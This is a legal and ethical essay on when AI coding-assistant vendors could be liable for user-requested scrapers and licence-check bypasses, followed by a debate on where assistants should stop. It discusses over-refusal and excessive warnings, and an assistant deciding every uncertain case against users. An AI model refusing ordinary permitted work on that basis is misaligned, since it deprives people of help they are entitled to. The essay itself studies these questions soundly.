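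On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing either that the provider *induced* infringement by encouraging it through specific acts, such as advertising, or that the service is *tailored* to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing.

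The retailer would probably lose under this test. People use coding assistants for many kinds of lawful work, and the vendor did not advertise this one as a way to take other companies' photographs. The vendor's usage policy also prohibits infringement, which helps its case because Thomas counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in Cox's favour.

The retailer's best argument might come from the owner's conversation with the assistant. Suppose the owner had asked only for prices and the assistant suggested taking the photographs too. The retailer could call that active encouragement by the vendor's own product. The vendor would answer that inducement requires a purpose, and that nobody who worked for it had chosen to make the suggestion. The older cases don't settle this, because a video recorder never suggests what to record.

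### The *Cox* concurrence and the first rulings since

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to limiting contributory liability to inducement and tailoring. She would have kept the older doctrine of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what the defendant knew when it acted. Cox would still have won under her approach because it knew only that somebody had used a particular connection to infringe, and a whole family or a hospital might share that connection.

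An AI vendor may have far more information than Cox did, because the owner may have pasted the retailer's letter into the conversation and explained exactly what he meant to copy. The vendor would be more exposed to liability under Sotomayor's approach, but only Thomas's opinion binds lower courts.

Ochoa prefers the concurrence. He argues that Thomas overlooked the difference between a product and a service: Sony had no further dealings with people who bought a Betamax, while a service provider deals with its customers continually and can stop serving them. His criticism applies even more strongly to an assistant, which receives each request before it answers. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse the majority of mangling the ordinary meaning of "intent".

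Most commentators think *Cox* favours AI developers. In AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, the law professor Daniel Lyons thinks they are unlikely to be contributorily liable when users independently generate infringing content. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) largely agrees, but warns that product design, marketing and internal messages could still prove intent. For example, a vendor might be liable if it built a workflow specifically for copying protected material.

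*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided on 5 May 2026, tested that kind of claim. Authors alleged that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models included scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the federal court in northern California looked at the scripts instead of the whole toolkit, found it plausible that they had no lawful use, and let the claim continue.

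The retailer would like a court to view the owner's script the same way. But NVIDIA allegedly wrote its scripts and distributed them to customers, so someone there presumably knew what they were for, whereas it may be that nobody at the AI vendor ever saw the owner's script. The script could also be used to collect photographs with the retailer's permission, so it is harder to argue that it has no lawful use.

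A vendor that ignores complaints takes a greater risk. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter* (2026), a photographer alleged that Twitter did nothing about more than 100 notices identifying copies of his pictures. A federal court in California distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The court ruled before either side had presented evidence, and its ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, under which even knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough for liability. Still, the retailer should tell the vendor which account is copying its photographs.

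*Cox* also did not change the rule on *vicarious liability*. A company is vicariously liable for infringement, even infringement it doesn't know about, if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. The vendor can close the owner's account, and most courts treat that as enough control. The financial interest is harder to prove. An appeals court had already rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, and many people also pay a flat monthly fee for AI assistants. A vendor that charges by usage earns a little more from each script, but it would earn the same from a lawful script of equal length.

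### Whether the vendor has trafficked in a bypass tool

Under Section 1201, the retailer can sue the vendor for the vendor's own conduct, because the trafficking ban applies to anyone who makes or provides a forbidden tool.

Good arguments under *Cox* may not help a vendor against a claim under section 1201. In *RealNetworks v. Streambox* (2000), a federal court in Seattle considered a program that passed itself off as RealPlayer, a media player, to save protected streams. The court held that a product can violate section 1201 even if *Sony* would protect its maker from a copyright claim.

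Handing a script to one user seems enough to "provide" it. Congress wrote "to the public" after "offer" but not after "provide", and the ban sets no minimum number of recipients. The vendor could argue that the user made the tool himself and used the assistant much as an author uses a word processor. *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", and the vendor could cite that ruling. But the ruling interpreted the word "access" in another statute. Unlike a word processor, the assistant may also have worked out how to pass the bot check for a user who could not have done so.

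The outcome would then depend on what the court treats as the tool. A general-purpose assistant easily passes the design test, since circumvention is a tiny part of what it does. It also passes the marketing test, unless the vendor advertises it as a way past bot checks. The script is much more likely to fail, and a court that followed *Nazemian* would examine the script, or even just the lines that defeat the check.

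The vendor has a better argument about purpose. A tool is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of" circumvention only if somebody had that purpose. The owner did, but the vendor's engineers trained a model to write code in general. If purpose means the designer's intention, the vendor could escape liability for a script that its engineers never considered. The retailer would say that a court should infer purpose from what the script does. Otherwise, the same script would be forbidden if a freelance programmer wrote it but lawful if a model did, and a company could avoid the ban by automating its toolmaking, which Congress can hardly have wanted.

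Section 1201 also states that makers of computing products need not design them to respond to any particular technical protection, provided the products are not forbidden tools. A vendor could cite this provision if the retailer claimed the vendor had a duty to train its model to recognise SearchGuard or any other bot check. It would not help if the court decided the script itself was a forbidden tool.

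Vendors' risk also depends on how broadly courts define an access control. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a federal court in northern California let a circumvention claim proceed over YouTube videos that anyone could watch. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, warns that modern websites routinely use encrypted links, changing tokens and rate limits. If all of these count as access controls, ordinary data collection would look like circumvention, and many scrapers that assistants write could be forbidden tools.

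If 10,000 users received such scripts and a court counted each script as one violation, statutory damages would total $2 million to $25 million. After a series of complaints about the same site, the vendor would struggle to get the damages reduced by claiming ignorance.

### Inducing a breach of contract

The vendor never agreed to the retailer's terms, so it cannot breach them. But an outsider who persuades someone to break a contract can be liable for *inducing breach*. The modern rule comes from an 1853 English case in which Benjamin Lumley, a theatre manager, accused his rival Frederick Gye of luring away the opera singer Johanna Wagner. The court held that Lumley could sue Gye, but Lumley lost at trial because the jury accepted that Gye had believed Wagner was free to leave.

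In California, the retailer would have to prove that it had a valid contract with the owner, that the vendor knew about the contract and intentionally acted to bring about a breach, and that the breach happened and caused a loss. The state also recognises a broader claim for interfering with a contract, for which it is enough that the vendor knew its actions were certain or substantially certain to interfere.

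Knowledge is the hardest part to prove. Every vendor knows that some of its customers will break some website's terms, but that doesn't mean it knows about the owner's contract with this retailer. If the owner pasted in the terms, the vendor's computers stored them, but perhaps no employee read them. In *hiQ*, Judge Chen would not assume that LinkedIn knew even what its own employees had discussed by email. A court might still refuse to let a company claim ignorance because only software read its messages. No court seems to have decided this point.

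The retailer can address the problem by writing to the vendor, identifying the account and enclosing the terms. If the vendor then keeps helping that account get around the terms, it can hardly claim that it didn't know about them.

The vendor could also argue that it didn't persuade the owner, because he had already decided to break the terms when he asked for the script. This is a good answer to the inducement claim but a weaker one to the interference claim, which doesn't require persuasion.

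California gives the vendor another defence. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that someone who interferes with a contract that either party may end at will is liable only if the interference was wrongful for some other reason. Many websites let users leave at any time and reserve the right to close accounts. If the retailer's terms work that way, the retailer would have to show that the vendor also violated a statute or committed some other wrong. Helping a user write a plain scraper for public pages would rarely meet that requirement, but helping with one that defeats a bot check might.

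Vendors can raise copyright preemption too, though it is less reliable here than it was for Bright Data. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), Altera sold programmable chips and software for configuring them, and its licence forbade customers to use the software's output with other companies' chips. Clear Logic asked Altera's customers for that output to make cheaper replacements. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt Altera's claim, because the claim was about how customers used the output rather than copying it.

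By the same reasoning, the retailer's claim is most likely to survive if it concerns automated logins and least likely if it concerns copying photographs. *Altera* also involved much clearer knowledge than most AI cases would, because Clear Logic's business depended on customers breaking that particular licence. An AI vendor's business would be almost unaffected if every user obeyed the retailer's terms.

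British law also requires actual knowledge. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords held that a defendant must know that its act will cause a breach, and that it is not enough that a reasonable company would have known. The court treated deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge.

### Helping someone commit a computer crime

Federal law punishes a person who aids a crime as if they had committed it, and the CFAA separately punishes conspiracy. A prosecutor would have to prove that the vendor intended to help the owner enter the retailer's computer unlawfully, or agreed with him to do it. Either would be very difficult to prove if none of the vendor's employees knew about the owner.

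It is unclear whether the retailer can bring a civil claim on the same basis. The CFAA lets an injured party sue "the violator" and does not mention people who help. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a statute allowing civil suits also allows suits against those who aid the wrongdoer. Some district courts have accepted civil conspiracy claims under the CFAA, but they expect specific allegations of an agreement, and an automated answer to a customer's request is hardly an agreement.

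Even if the CFAA allowed civil claims for aiding and abetting, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) would make the retailer's claim hard to win. A gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute that expressly covers aiding and abetting. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it.

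The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas, who also wrote this opinion, held that a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrongful act to help it succeed. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any of their billions of other users and had no special connection to the attack. Thomas contrasted them with the defendant in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), who lived with a burglar and kept the accounts for his stolen goods. She was liable when he killed a man during a burglary, although she had not known about the killing.

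Like Twitter, the vendor offers the same service to everyone, but it did more for the owner than Twitter did for the gunman, because its assistant wrote the program that carried out the unlawful act, while Twitter let people post. Thomas explained that the more direct and substantial the help, the easier it is to infer that the defendant meant to give it. He also left room for claims against companies that provide routine services in an unusual way. Even with help as direct as the assistant's, the retailer would still need evidence that someone at the vendor had consciously taken part.

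California's computer-access statute may be more useful to the retailer. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission provides or assists in providing a means of accessing" a computer in violation of the statute, and it lets the computer's owner sue. The retailer would not have to rely on a theory of aiding and abetting, but it would still have to prove that the vendor acted knowingly.

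In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for unauthorised access. Knowing in general that some users misbehave probably isn't enough, since the supplier must hold that belief about the program it supplied. The offence would be more likely to apply if the vendor's staff had reviewed the conversation and left the assistant running.

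### Section 230 and the copyright safe harbours

American internet companies usually defend against lawsuits about their users with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that *another* person or company provided. If section 230 covered the owner's script, it could defeat the contract claim, the claim under California's statute and perhaps a civil claim under the CFAA.

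Section 230 probably does not cover code that the assistant wrote. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and the owner supplied only a request. At the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing among other people's content and so falls outside the protection. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. These remarks do not bind a court, and no appeals court seems to have decided the question.

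The vendor would have a better argument for protection if the owner had pasted in his own finished script and the assistant had only tidied its layout. The Ninth Circuit denies protection to services that contribute materially to what makes the content unlawful, so the argument would be weaker if the assistant had added the code that passes the bot check.

Vendors also have trouble claiming section 230 protection while defending themselves against programmers' lawsuits. GitHub won *Doe v. GitHub* because Copilot's output was new, but section 230 covers information provided by others, so a company that creates new work is unlikely to qualify.

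Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". The second exception plainly allows the copyright claim. It should allow the trafficking claim too, because section 1201 is part of the federal copyright code and protects copyrighted works.

The DMCA separately protects online services through *safe harbours*, which cover transmitting material, caching it, hosting it for users and linking to it. A script that the vendor's own model wrote fits none of these well. Even if the vendor did qualify, the safe harbours would not protect it against a claim of trafficking in a circumvention tool, because they limit liability only for "infringement of copyright", and trafficking is a different wrong. Under the statute, failing to qualify does not weaken the vendor's other defences, and Thomas relied on that rule in *Cox*.

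### How vendors shift the risk to customers

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the output, as long as they left its filters on and were not trying to infringe. OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar protection for business customers over the next few months.

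These promises were meant for a company whose programmer unknowingly uses generated code that resembles someone else's. They would do little for the owner of the comparison site. He may have a consumer account, which such promises normally don't cover. Anthropic's also excluded uses that the customer knew, or should have known, would violate other people's rights, and he had received the retailer's letter. The retailer's complaint is also about what he did with the script, not about the script copying anyone's code.

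Vendors' terms often require a business customer to indemnify the vendor, which means covering its losses if the customer's use leads to a lawsuit. If the retailer won $50,000 from the vendor, the vendor could try to recover it from the owner. But the retailer never agreed to those terms and can still sue the vendor first, and the vendor can recover only what the owner is able to pay. California law also voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. A vendor that knowingly supplied a forbidden tool might therefore have to bear the loss itself.

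### When the vendor's agent runs the script

So far the owner has run the script on his own computer. But many coding assistants can now run programs as well as write them, sometimes on the vendor's servers. If the script ran there, the retailer might not need to rely on secondary liability, because it could claim that the vendor itself copied the photographs, got past the bot check and entered the account.

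The copyright claim would depend on who made the copies. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a customer who pressed a button to record a programme on a cable company's servers made the copy, not the company. The AI vendor would rely on this, since its agent acted on the owner's request. The retailer would answer that a recorder copies what the customer selects, whereas an agent may select which pages to open and which files to save. The comparison becomes weaker as the owner leaves more of those choices to the agent.

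The same facts strengthen the section 1201 claim. A vendor whose own servers pass the retailer's bot check would be even more directly involved than Perplexity allegedly was in Reddit's case, where SerpApi supplied the bypass.

Under the CFAA, where the agent runs could decide whether the vendor is liable. Perplexity won its appeal largely because its servers never contacted Amazon's. An agent that signs in to the retailer's site from the vendor's data centre contacts the retailer's computers directly, so the vendor could not make that argument. The vendor of an agent that works through the user's browser could make it, but would still face the tort claims the ruling left open.

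The vendor might still escape CFAA liability at first, because the statute requires intentional access without authorisation and the retailer sent its letter only to the owner. But if the vendor kept sending its agent in from its own servers once the retailer had written to it too, it would be in much the same position as Power Ventures after Facebook's letter.

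## Arguments over where an assistant should stop

Whether an assistant should write a script is a separate question from whether a court would hold its vendor liable for it. An assistant could refuse to help with anything that breaches terms of service, only with what is illegal, or only with what would cause serious harm, legal or not. It could also leave the choice to a user who knows the risks.

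Two requests show how these positions differ. In the first, the owner of the price-comparison site wants a script that reads a few hundred public product pages a night from a retailer whose terms ban scraping. In the second, he wants a patch for the photo editor he bought, because its vendor has closed the server that checked his licence. The table assumes that he lives in California, that he accepted both companies' terms, and that a court would treat the licence check as an access control.

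| Where the assistant stops | Price scraper | Patch for the photo editor |
|---|---|---|
| Any terms breach | Refuse | Refuse |
| Illegality | Help | Refuse |
| Serious harm | Help, if the script is slow | Help |
| The informed user's choice | Help, after explaining the terms | Help, after explaining section 1201 |

Drawing the line at illegality oddly means the assistant would help the owner take data from a company that objects, but not help him use a program he has paid for.

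### Breaking a promise and paying for it

The case for stopping at any breach of terms is that people should keep their promises. The owner clicked "I agree", so in some sense he promised the retailer not to scrape.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the Supreme Court, took a narrower view of contracts in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He wrote that the legal duty to keep a contract means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Richard Posner (2009), in *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker*, developed this into an economic theory in which a contract is an option either to perform or to pay.

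Suppose a seller has promised goods to one customer, and a second offers more for them than the first would lose by going without. If the seller breaks the first contract, compensates that customer and sells to the second, this is an *efficient breach*, because the seller and the second customer are better off and the first is no worse off. Posner opposes routinely ordering sellers to perform, because the seller would then have to pay the first customer to release him from the contract, and they might not agree on a price.

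If the scraper costs the retailer $20 a year in server capacity and earns its owner $2,000, he could pay for the damage and still be $1,980 better off. But Posner's argument depends on him paying. Someone who scrapes quietly and hopes the retailer never checks its logs breaks the terms without paying, and the retailer is very unlikely to sue for $20. The theory is a better defence for a person who breaks the terms openly and offers to cover the cost.

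Holmes gives the owner even less support. He asked his audience to set morality aside only while he explained how to predict what courts will do, and he did not argue that breaking a promise is morally fine.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin denies that paying damages is as good as keeping a contract. In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), she argued that contract law departs from the morality of promising because it normally awards money instead of ordering people to do what they promised. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, a reply, accepts much of her account but disagrees on this point. Another reply, *What's Morality Got To Do With It?*, doubts that moral ideas about personal promises are very relevant to contracts between strangers.

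Even if Shiffrin is right, her argument applies to the person who made the promise, and the assistant made no promise to the retailer. Helping someone break a promise can still be wrong, as when a friend helps a husband hide an affair, but how wrong it is depends on what the promise protects. Here it protects a little server capacity and the retailer's control over who collects its price data.

Shavell (2009), in *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral*, argues that contracts never cover every situation, so a breach in a situation they left out may not violate any promise the parties meant to make. The photo editor's licence bans modification, but its drafters probably assumed the server would be running. The owner can fairly say he never agreed to leave a program he had paid for permanently useless. His argument is weaker if the licence let the vendor close the server, as many do. The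 argument doesn't help with the scraper, because the retailer's terms prohibit exactly what the user wants to do.

### Terms that hardly anyone reads

Most people who click "I agree" don't know what they are agreeing to. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read a small part of it.

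In *Boilerplate* (2013), the law professor Margaret Jane Radin argued that calling acceptance of standard terms "consent" makes the word meaningless. She also objected that companies use these terms to take away rights that legislatures have given people, such as the right to go to court. Mark Lemley, who later questioned AI vendors' own terms with Peter Henderson, found in *Terms of Use* (2006) that courts had begun to enforce terms nobody had actively accepted, but almost entirely against businesses. He warned against extending those rulings to consumers.

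These criticisms apply better to the photo editor than to the scraper. Someone who buys photo-editing software is an ordinary consumer with no power to change the licence. The owner of a comparison site runs a business that depends on other companies' websites, and can reasonably be expected to check whether they allow scraping.

The retailer could also answer that a rule may be fair even if nobody reads it, because bots use server capacity that the retailer pays for. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikipedia lets anyone copy its articles, so its complaint was about the load on its servers.

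One scraper reading 300 pages a night is no burden to an ordinary retailer. But if an assistant wrote the same script for 10,000 people, the retailer would receive 3 million extra requests a day, or about 35 every second. The assistant's vendor has to consider that total, even though each user's script does no damage on its own. The sensible response is to write scripts that run slowly and don't fetch the same page twice. Refusing everyone would also prevent the load, but it would block many harmless uses.

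The retailer also loses some control over how its prices are shown, since it cannot correct an out-of-date price on the owner's site or choose which competitors appear beside it. These losses are hard to value, which is a problem for Posner's theory. He accepts that a court may order performance where money is not a workable remedy, and in those cases the promise is no longer a choice between performing and paying damages. But shoppers benefit from comparing prices, and a retailer's wish to prevent that deserves little sympathy.

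### The case for following the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should refuse to act illegally for their *principals*, the people they work for. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good. They expect some customers to want henchmen, so the market may not prevent them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that society has not rejected autonomous agents, contrary to an old prediction that it would unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

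The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) give several reasons to prefer law to a set of moral principles. Democratic legislatures make law, its written sources are known, it is usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that AI companies now write most of the rules for their models, with too little public input. They see obeying the law as a "lower bound" on how AI should behave that developers can supplement with other rules.

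The argument from democracy is also a good reason not to stop at every breach of terms, because no legislature voted for the retailer's ban on bots. The retailer could reply that the law makes contracts binding, but the remedy the law provides for a breach is usually a modest payment.

It isn't obvious what following the law means for software. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, observes that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI currently has no legal duties to obey. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking what the law would require of a human in the same position. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces a similar idea to the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law whatever the principal wants.

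This test works well for coding assistants. A freelance programmer who writes the price scraper has no contract with the retailer to break, but if she writes the patch for the photo editor, she may violate section 1201 herself by making and providing a bypass tool. An assistant therefore has a principled reason to treat the two requests differently, even if the patch seems more deserving.

### Problems with using the law as the limit

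O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mainly about future agents that could do anything a human expert can do on a computer, rather than about price scrapers. They think the case for law-following is strongest when such agents exercise government power, and they are unsure when private agents should have to meet the same standard. They don't insist that agents obey every law, and they name central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law as the most important.

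They are cautious partly because some statutes cover far more conduct than anyone wants to punish. An assistant that followed the government's reading of the CFAA before *Van Buren* would have had to treat many ordinary terms breaches as crimes. Section 1201 probably still prohibits a reader from unlocking her own e-books, but she has some freedom to do so in practice because a lawsuit is unlikely. An assistant that always refuses takes that freedom away from anyone who can't write the code themselves.

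Participants in the workshop on law-following AI also discussed the problem of perfect enforcement. People often resent it even for laws they support, such as traffic laws, and automated monitoring of European data-protection rules could give rarely enforced provisions an effect that legislators never intended. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that may be illegal, and think legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. For example, if home video recorders had been built not to copy television programmes until a court approved, the Supreme Court might never have had the chance to rule that such copying is fair use.

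Another difficulty is deciding whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including where the AI operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the affected people live. If the owner of the photo editor moves from California to Amsterdam, EU law may allow him to disable the check. The place where he will run the patch seems the most sensible choice, since that is where he would be breaking the law. But an assistant may have only his network address to tell it where he is, and he can easily disguise that.

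The law may also be unsettled where he lives. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, without relying on evidence being hidden or a judge being bribed. The prediction is fairly easy for the scraper, because the Ninth Circuit has considered public web pages. It is harder for the photo editor, because judges disagree about whether a licence check controls access to code the user can already read. If the assistant refuses whenever a court *might* find a violation, it decides every uncertain case in the software vendor's favour.

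Even if the assistant knew the law perfectly, it would not know the facts, such as what the owner's licence says about closing the server, and it usually has to take his word for them.

### The lawyer's rule

Lawyers also have to decide how far to help clients whose plans may be unlawful. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt with their own changes. Under Model Rule 1.2(d), a lawyer may not advise or assist a client in conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but may discuss the legal consequences of anything the client proposes. Because the rule does not mention breach of contract, a lawyer can tell a client that breaking a contract would cost less than performing it, and then help the client break it.

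By this standard, an assistant could write the price scraper. The patch is closer to being prohibited. Violating section 1201 is a crime only if done wilfully and for gain. If the owner just wants to edit old family photographs, the patch is probably neither criminal nor fraudulent, and the model rule would not prohibit helping him, though it might if he needs the program for his business.

The legal profession has not agreed on where to stop either, and some states have stricter rules. New York Legal Ethics explains that New York's version uses "illegal" where the ABA's uses "criminal", but does not define "illegal". California's rule goes further and covers "a violation of any law, rule, or ruling of a tribunal", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Client transgressions*, which would include a purely civil violation of section 1201. A California lawyer could therefore explain how the law applies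 to the patch but could not knowingly help the owner violate it.

The official commentary on the rule, quoted in UMKC School of Law's *Counseling or Assisting Illegality or Fraud*, also distinguishes analysing questionable conduct from recommending "the means by which a crime or fraud might be committed". An assistant that follows the same distinction can explain how a licence check works and what section 1201 prohibits, even if it won't write the patch.

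The analogy fails in other ways. A lawyer mostly gives advice, which the client still has to act on, whereas an assistant can supply a working program. A lawyer also has more opportunity to investigate. The ABA's *Formal Opinion 491*, which concerns clients who may want to use a lawyer's services for a crime or fraud, accepts a reasonable evaluation based on inquiry and the information reasonably available. A lawyer can spend a week checking a client's identity and reading contracts, while an assistant has to answer at once, based on a few messages.

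A state can also discipline a lawyer who gets this wrong, and a client whose lawyer refuses can find another with different judgement. An assistant has no licence for a state to revoke, and its refusal may apply to millions of people. American law gives lawyers some protection from interference claims when they advise a client to break a contract, but no court seems to have extended that protection to AI vendors.

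### Judging by harm

Those who think an assistant should refuse only over serious harm treat the law as useful evidence of what hurts people, but not as decisive. Claude's constitution comes close to this view, since it has the model weigh the law against other considerations. *Blind Refusal* likewise criticises models for refusing without considering whether a rule deserves to be followed.

This position handles both of the owner's requests sensibly. A slow scraper does the retailer little harm, and the photo-editor patch restores something he paid for. It would still rule out logging in with a stolen password, overloading a server or posting cracked software for strangers, because these would harm other people. An assistant could also treat a photo editor like a video game, although the legal exemption for server closures covers only the game.

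The main objection is that the AI company decides what counts as serious. AI companies train on large amounts of web data, so they have a commercial reason to regard scraping as harmless. A court or legislature is more likely to hear from the websites. Software vendors might also point out that closing an old server encourages customers to buy a newer version, and that patches reduce those sales. The loss is real, but it is a weak reason to deprive someone of a permanent licence.

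Judging harm case by case is also less predictable than applying a statute. A user may get different answers on different days, and can argue a model into treating almost any request as harmless. The method is most reliable when the possible damage is small and easy to estimate, and in those cases it is better than automatically obeying either terms of service or statutes.

### Leaving the choice to the user

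The remaining position is that an assistant is a tool and that its user is an adult responsible for how he uses it. The user will run the script, and he is the person the retailer would normally sue. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the programmer Jeremy Howard's argument that "most people are not Bad Guys" and will use powerful models to create and protect. They also recognise that strict approval rules for private AI agents could seriously restrict personal liberty.

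There is a good case for leaving the decision to the user when he is risking only his own money or account. Once the assistant has explained the retailer's terms, the owner can judge better than the assistant whether getting the prices is worth risking a closed account. A user can also judge better whether to accept the small chance that the photo editor's vendor will sue him.

A user who understands the risks still has no right to impose them on others. Someone can fully understand the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and still steal a trade customer's password. The choice is also not the user's alone if the assistant's vendor could be liable, as it might be for trafficking in a bypass tool. If a vendor refuses to allow the patch mainly to protect itself, the assistant should say so, so that the user can look for help elsewhere without thinking the request was shameful.

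### Helping and stating the risk

An assistant could also write the code and explain what might go wrong. For the price scraper, it might tell the owner that the retailer's terms appear to ban automated collection, that the retailer could close his account, and that he should stop and get advice if the retailer objects in writing. This explanation takes two or three sentences and may tell him something he didn't know.

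Some evidence suggests that warnings change what people do. After a single general warning about the CFAA, ScrapeBench's human participants scraped fewer of the sites that banned scraping, though they may also have become more wary of sites without a ban. That warning would be misleading for a script that reads public pages in California. A specific warning should discourage fewer lawful uses, but ScrapeBench did not test one.

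Warnings lose their effect if they appear on every answer. If an assistant mentions lawsuits whenever a user wants to download a web page, people will soon learn to skip the warning. The assistant should warn only when something changes the risk, such as a known ban, a login or personal data.

A warning can also make the user's legal position worse. A warning about the scraper gives the owner actual notice of the retailer's ban, and one about section 1201 makes it harder for him to plead ignorance. Either warning might also help show that the AI vendor knew what its assistant was doing. These are poor reasons to keep users ignorant, but they mean that a warning followed by help doesn't protect anyone from liability.

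Model Rule 1.2(d) suggests a limit to this approach. A lawyer may explain the consequences of a crime but may not help commit it, even after the client has heard the explanation. Stating the risk is therefore a good alternative to refusing to write the price scraper, but it would not justify writing a script to get back into an account after the retailer has clearly banned the user. The photo-editor patch falls between the two, and a vendor willing to accept its own legal risk could reasonably allow it with a warning.

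### Claims of permission

Many people use AI models through another company's product. That company, called the *operator*, can give the model standing instructions, and it should be free to use them to make the assistant stricter. For example, a retailer can tell the assistant on its website not to write scrapers, and a customer who wants a scraper can go elsewhere.

It is harder to decide how far an operator can make the assistant more permissive. Suppose a market-research company tells the model that all its users have written permission to scrape the retailers they study. Only the retailers can grant that permission, but the company can report that they did. Its claim is more credible than an anonymous user's because it has a contract with the AI vendor and could lose its access for lying, though it also has a commercial reason to exaggerate. The assistant can reasonably accept the claim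 for ordinary scraping, but an instruction to ignore every website's terms includes no claim that anyone gave permission.

An operator's identity can also change the law that applies. A museum that preserves old video games may qualify for an exemption unavailable to a private collector. If the museum tells the assistant that its staff are restoring a game in its collection, that is relevant, though the exemption still doesn't cover supplying the tool.

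Users' claims are easier to invent, so a sensible test is how much damage the assistant would do if the claim were false. If the owner lies about the retailer allowing his slow price scraper, the retailer loses very little, so the assistant can take his word for it. In the photo editor case, the assistant may be able to confirm from public announcements that the server has closed. It can't confirm that the user bought a licence, but if he didn't, he only gets free use of a program that may no longer be on sale.

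The designer who lost her key makes almost the same claim, but her vendor still sells the program. If she is lying, a patch loses the vendor a sale, and if she is telling the truth, the vendor can probably replace her key. An assistant should therefore be more reluctant to write a patch for her than for the owner, even though she may be just as honest.

A claim also needs more support if it contradicts something the user has already shared. If the owner has pasted in a letter banning him from the retailer's site and then says the retailer has lifted the ban, the assistant can ask to see the retailer's message. He could forge one, but an honest user would have little trouble finding the real message.
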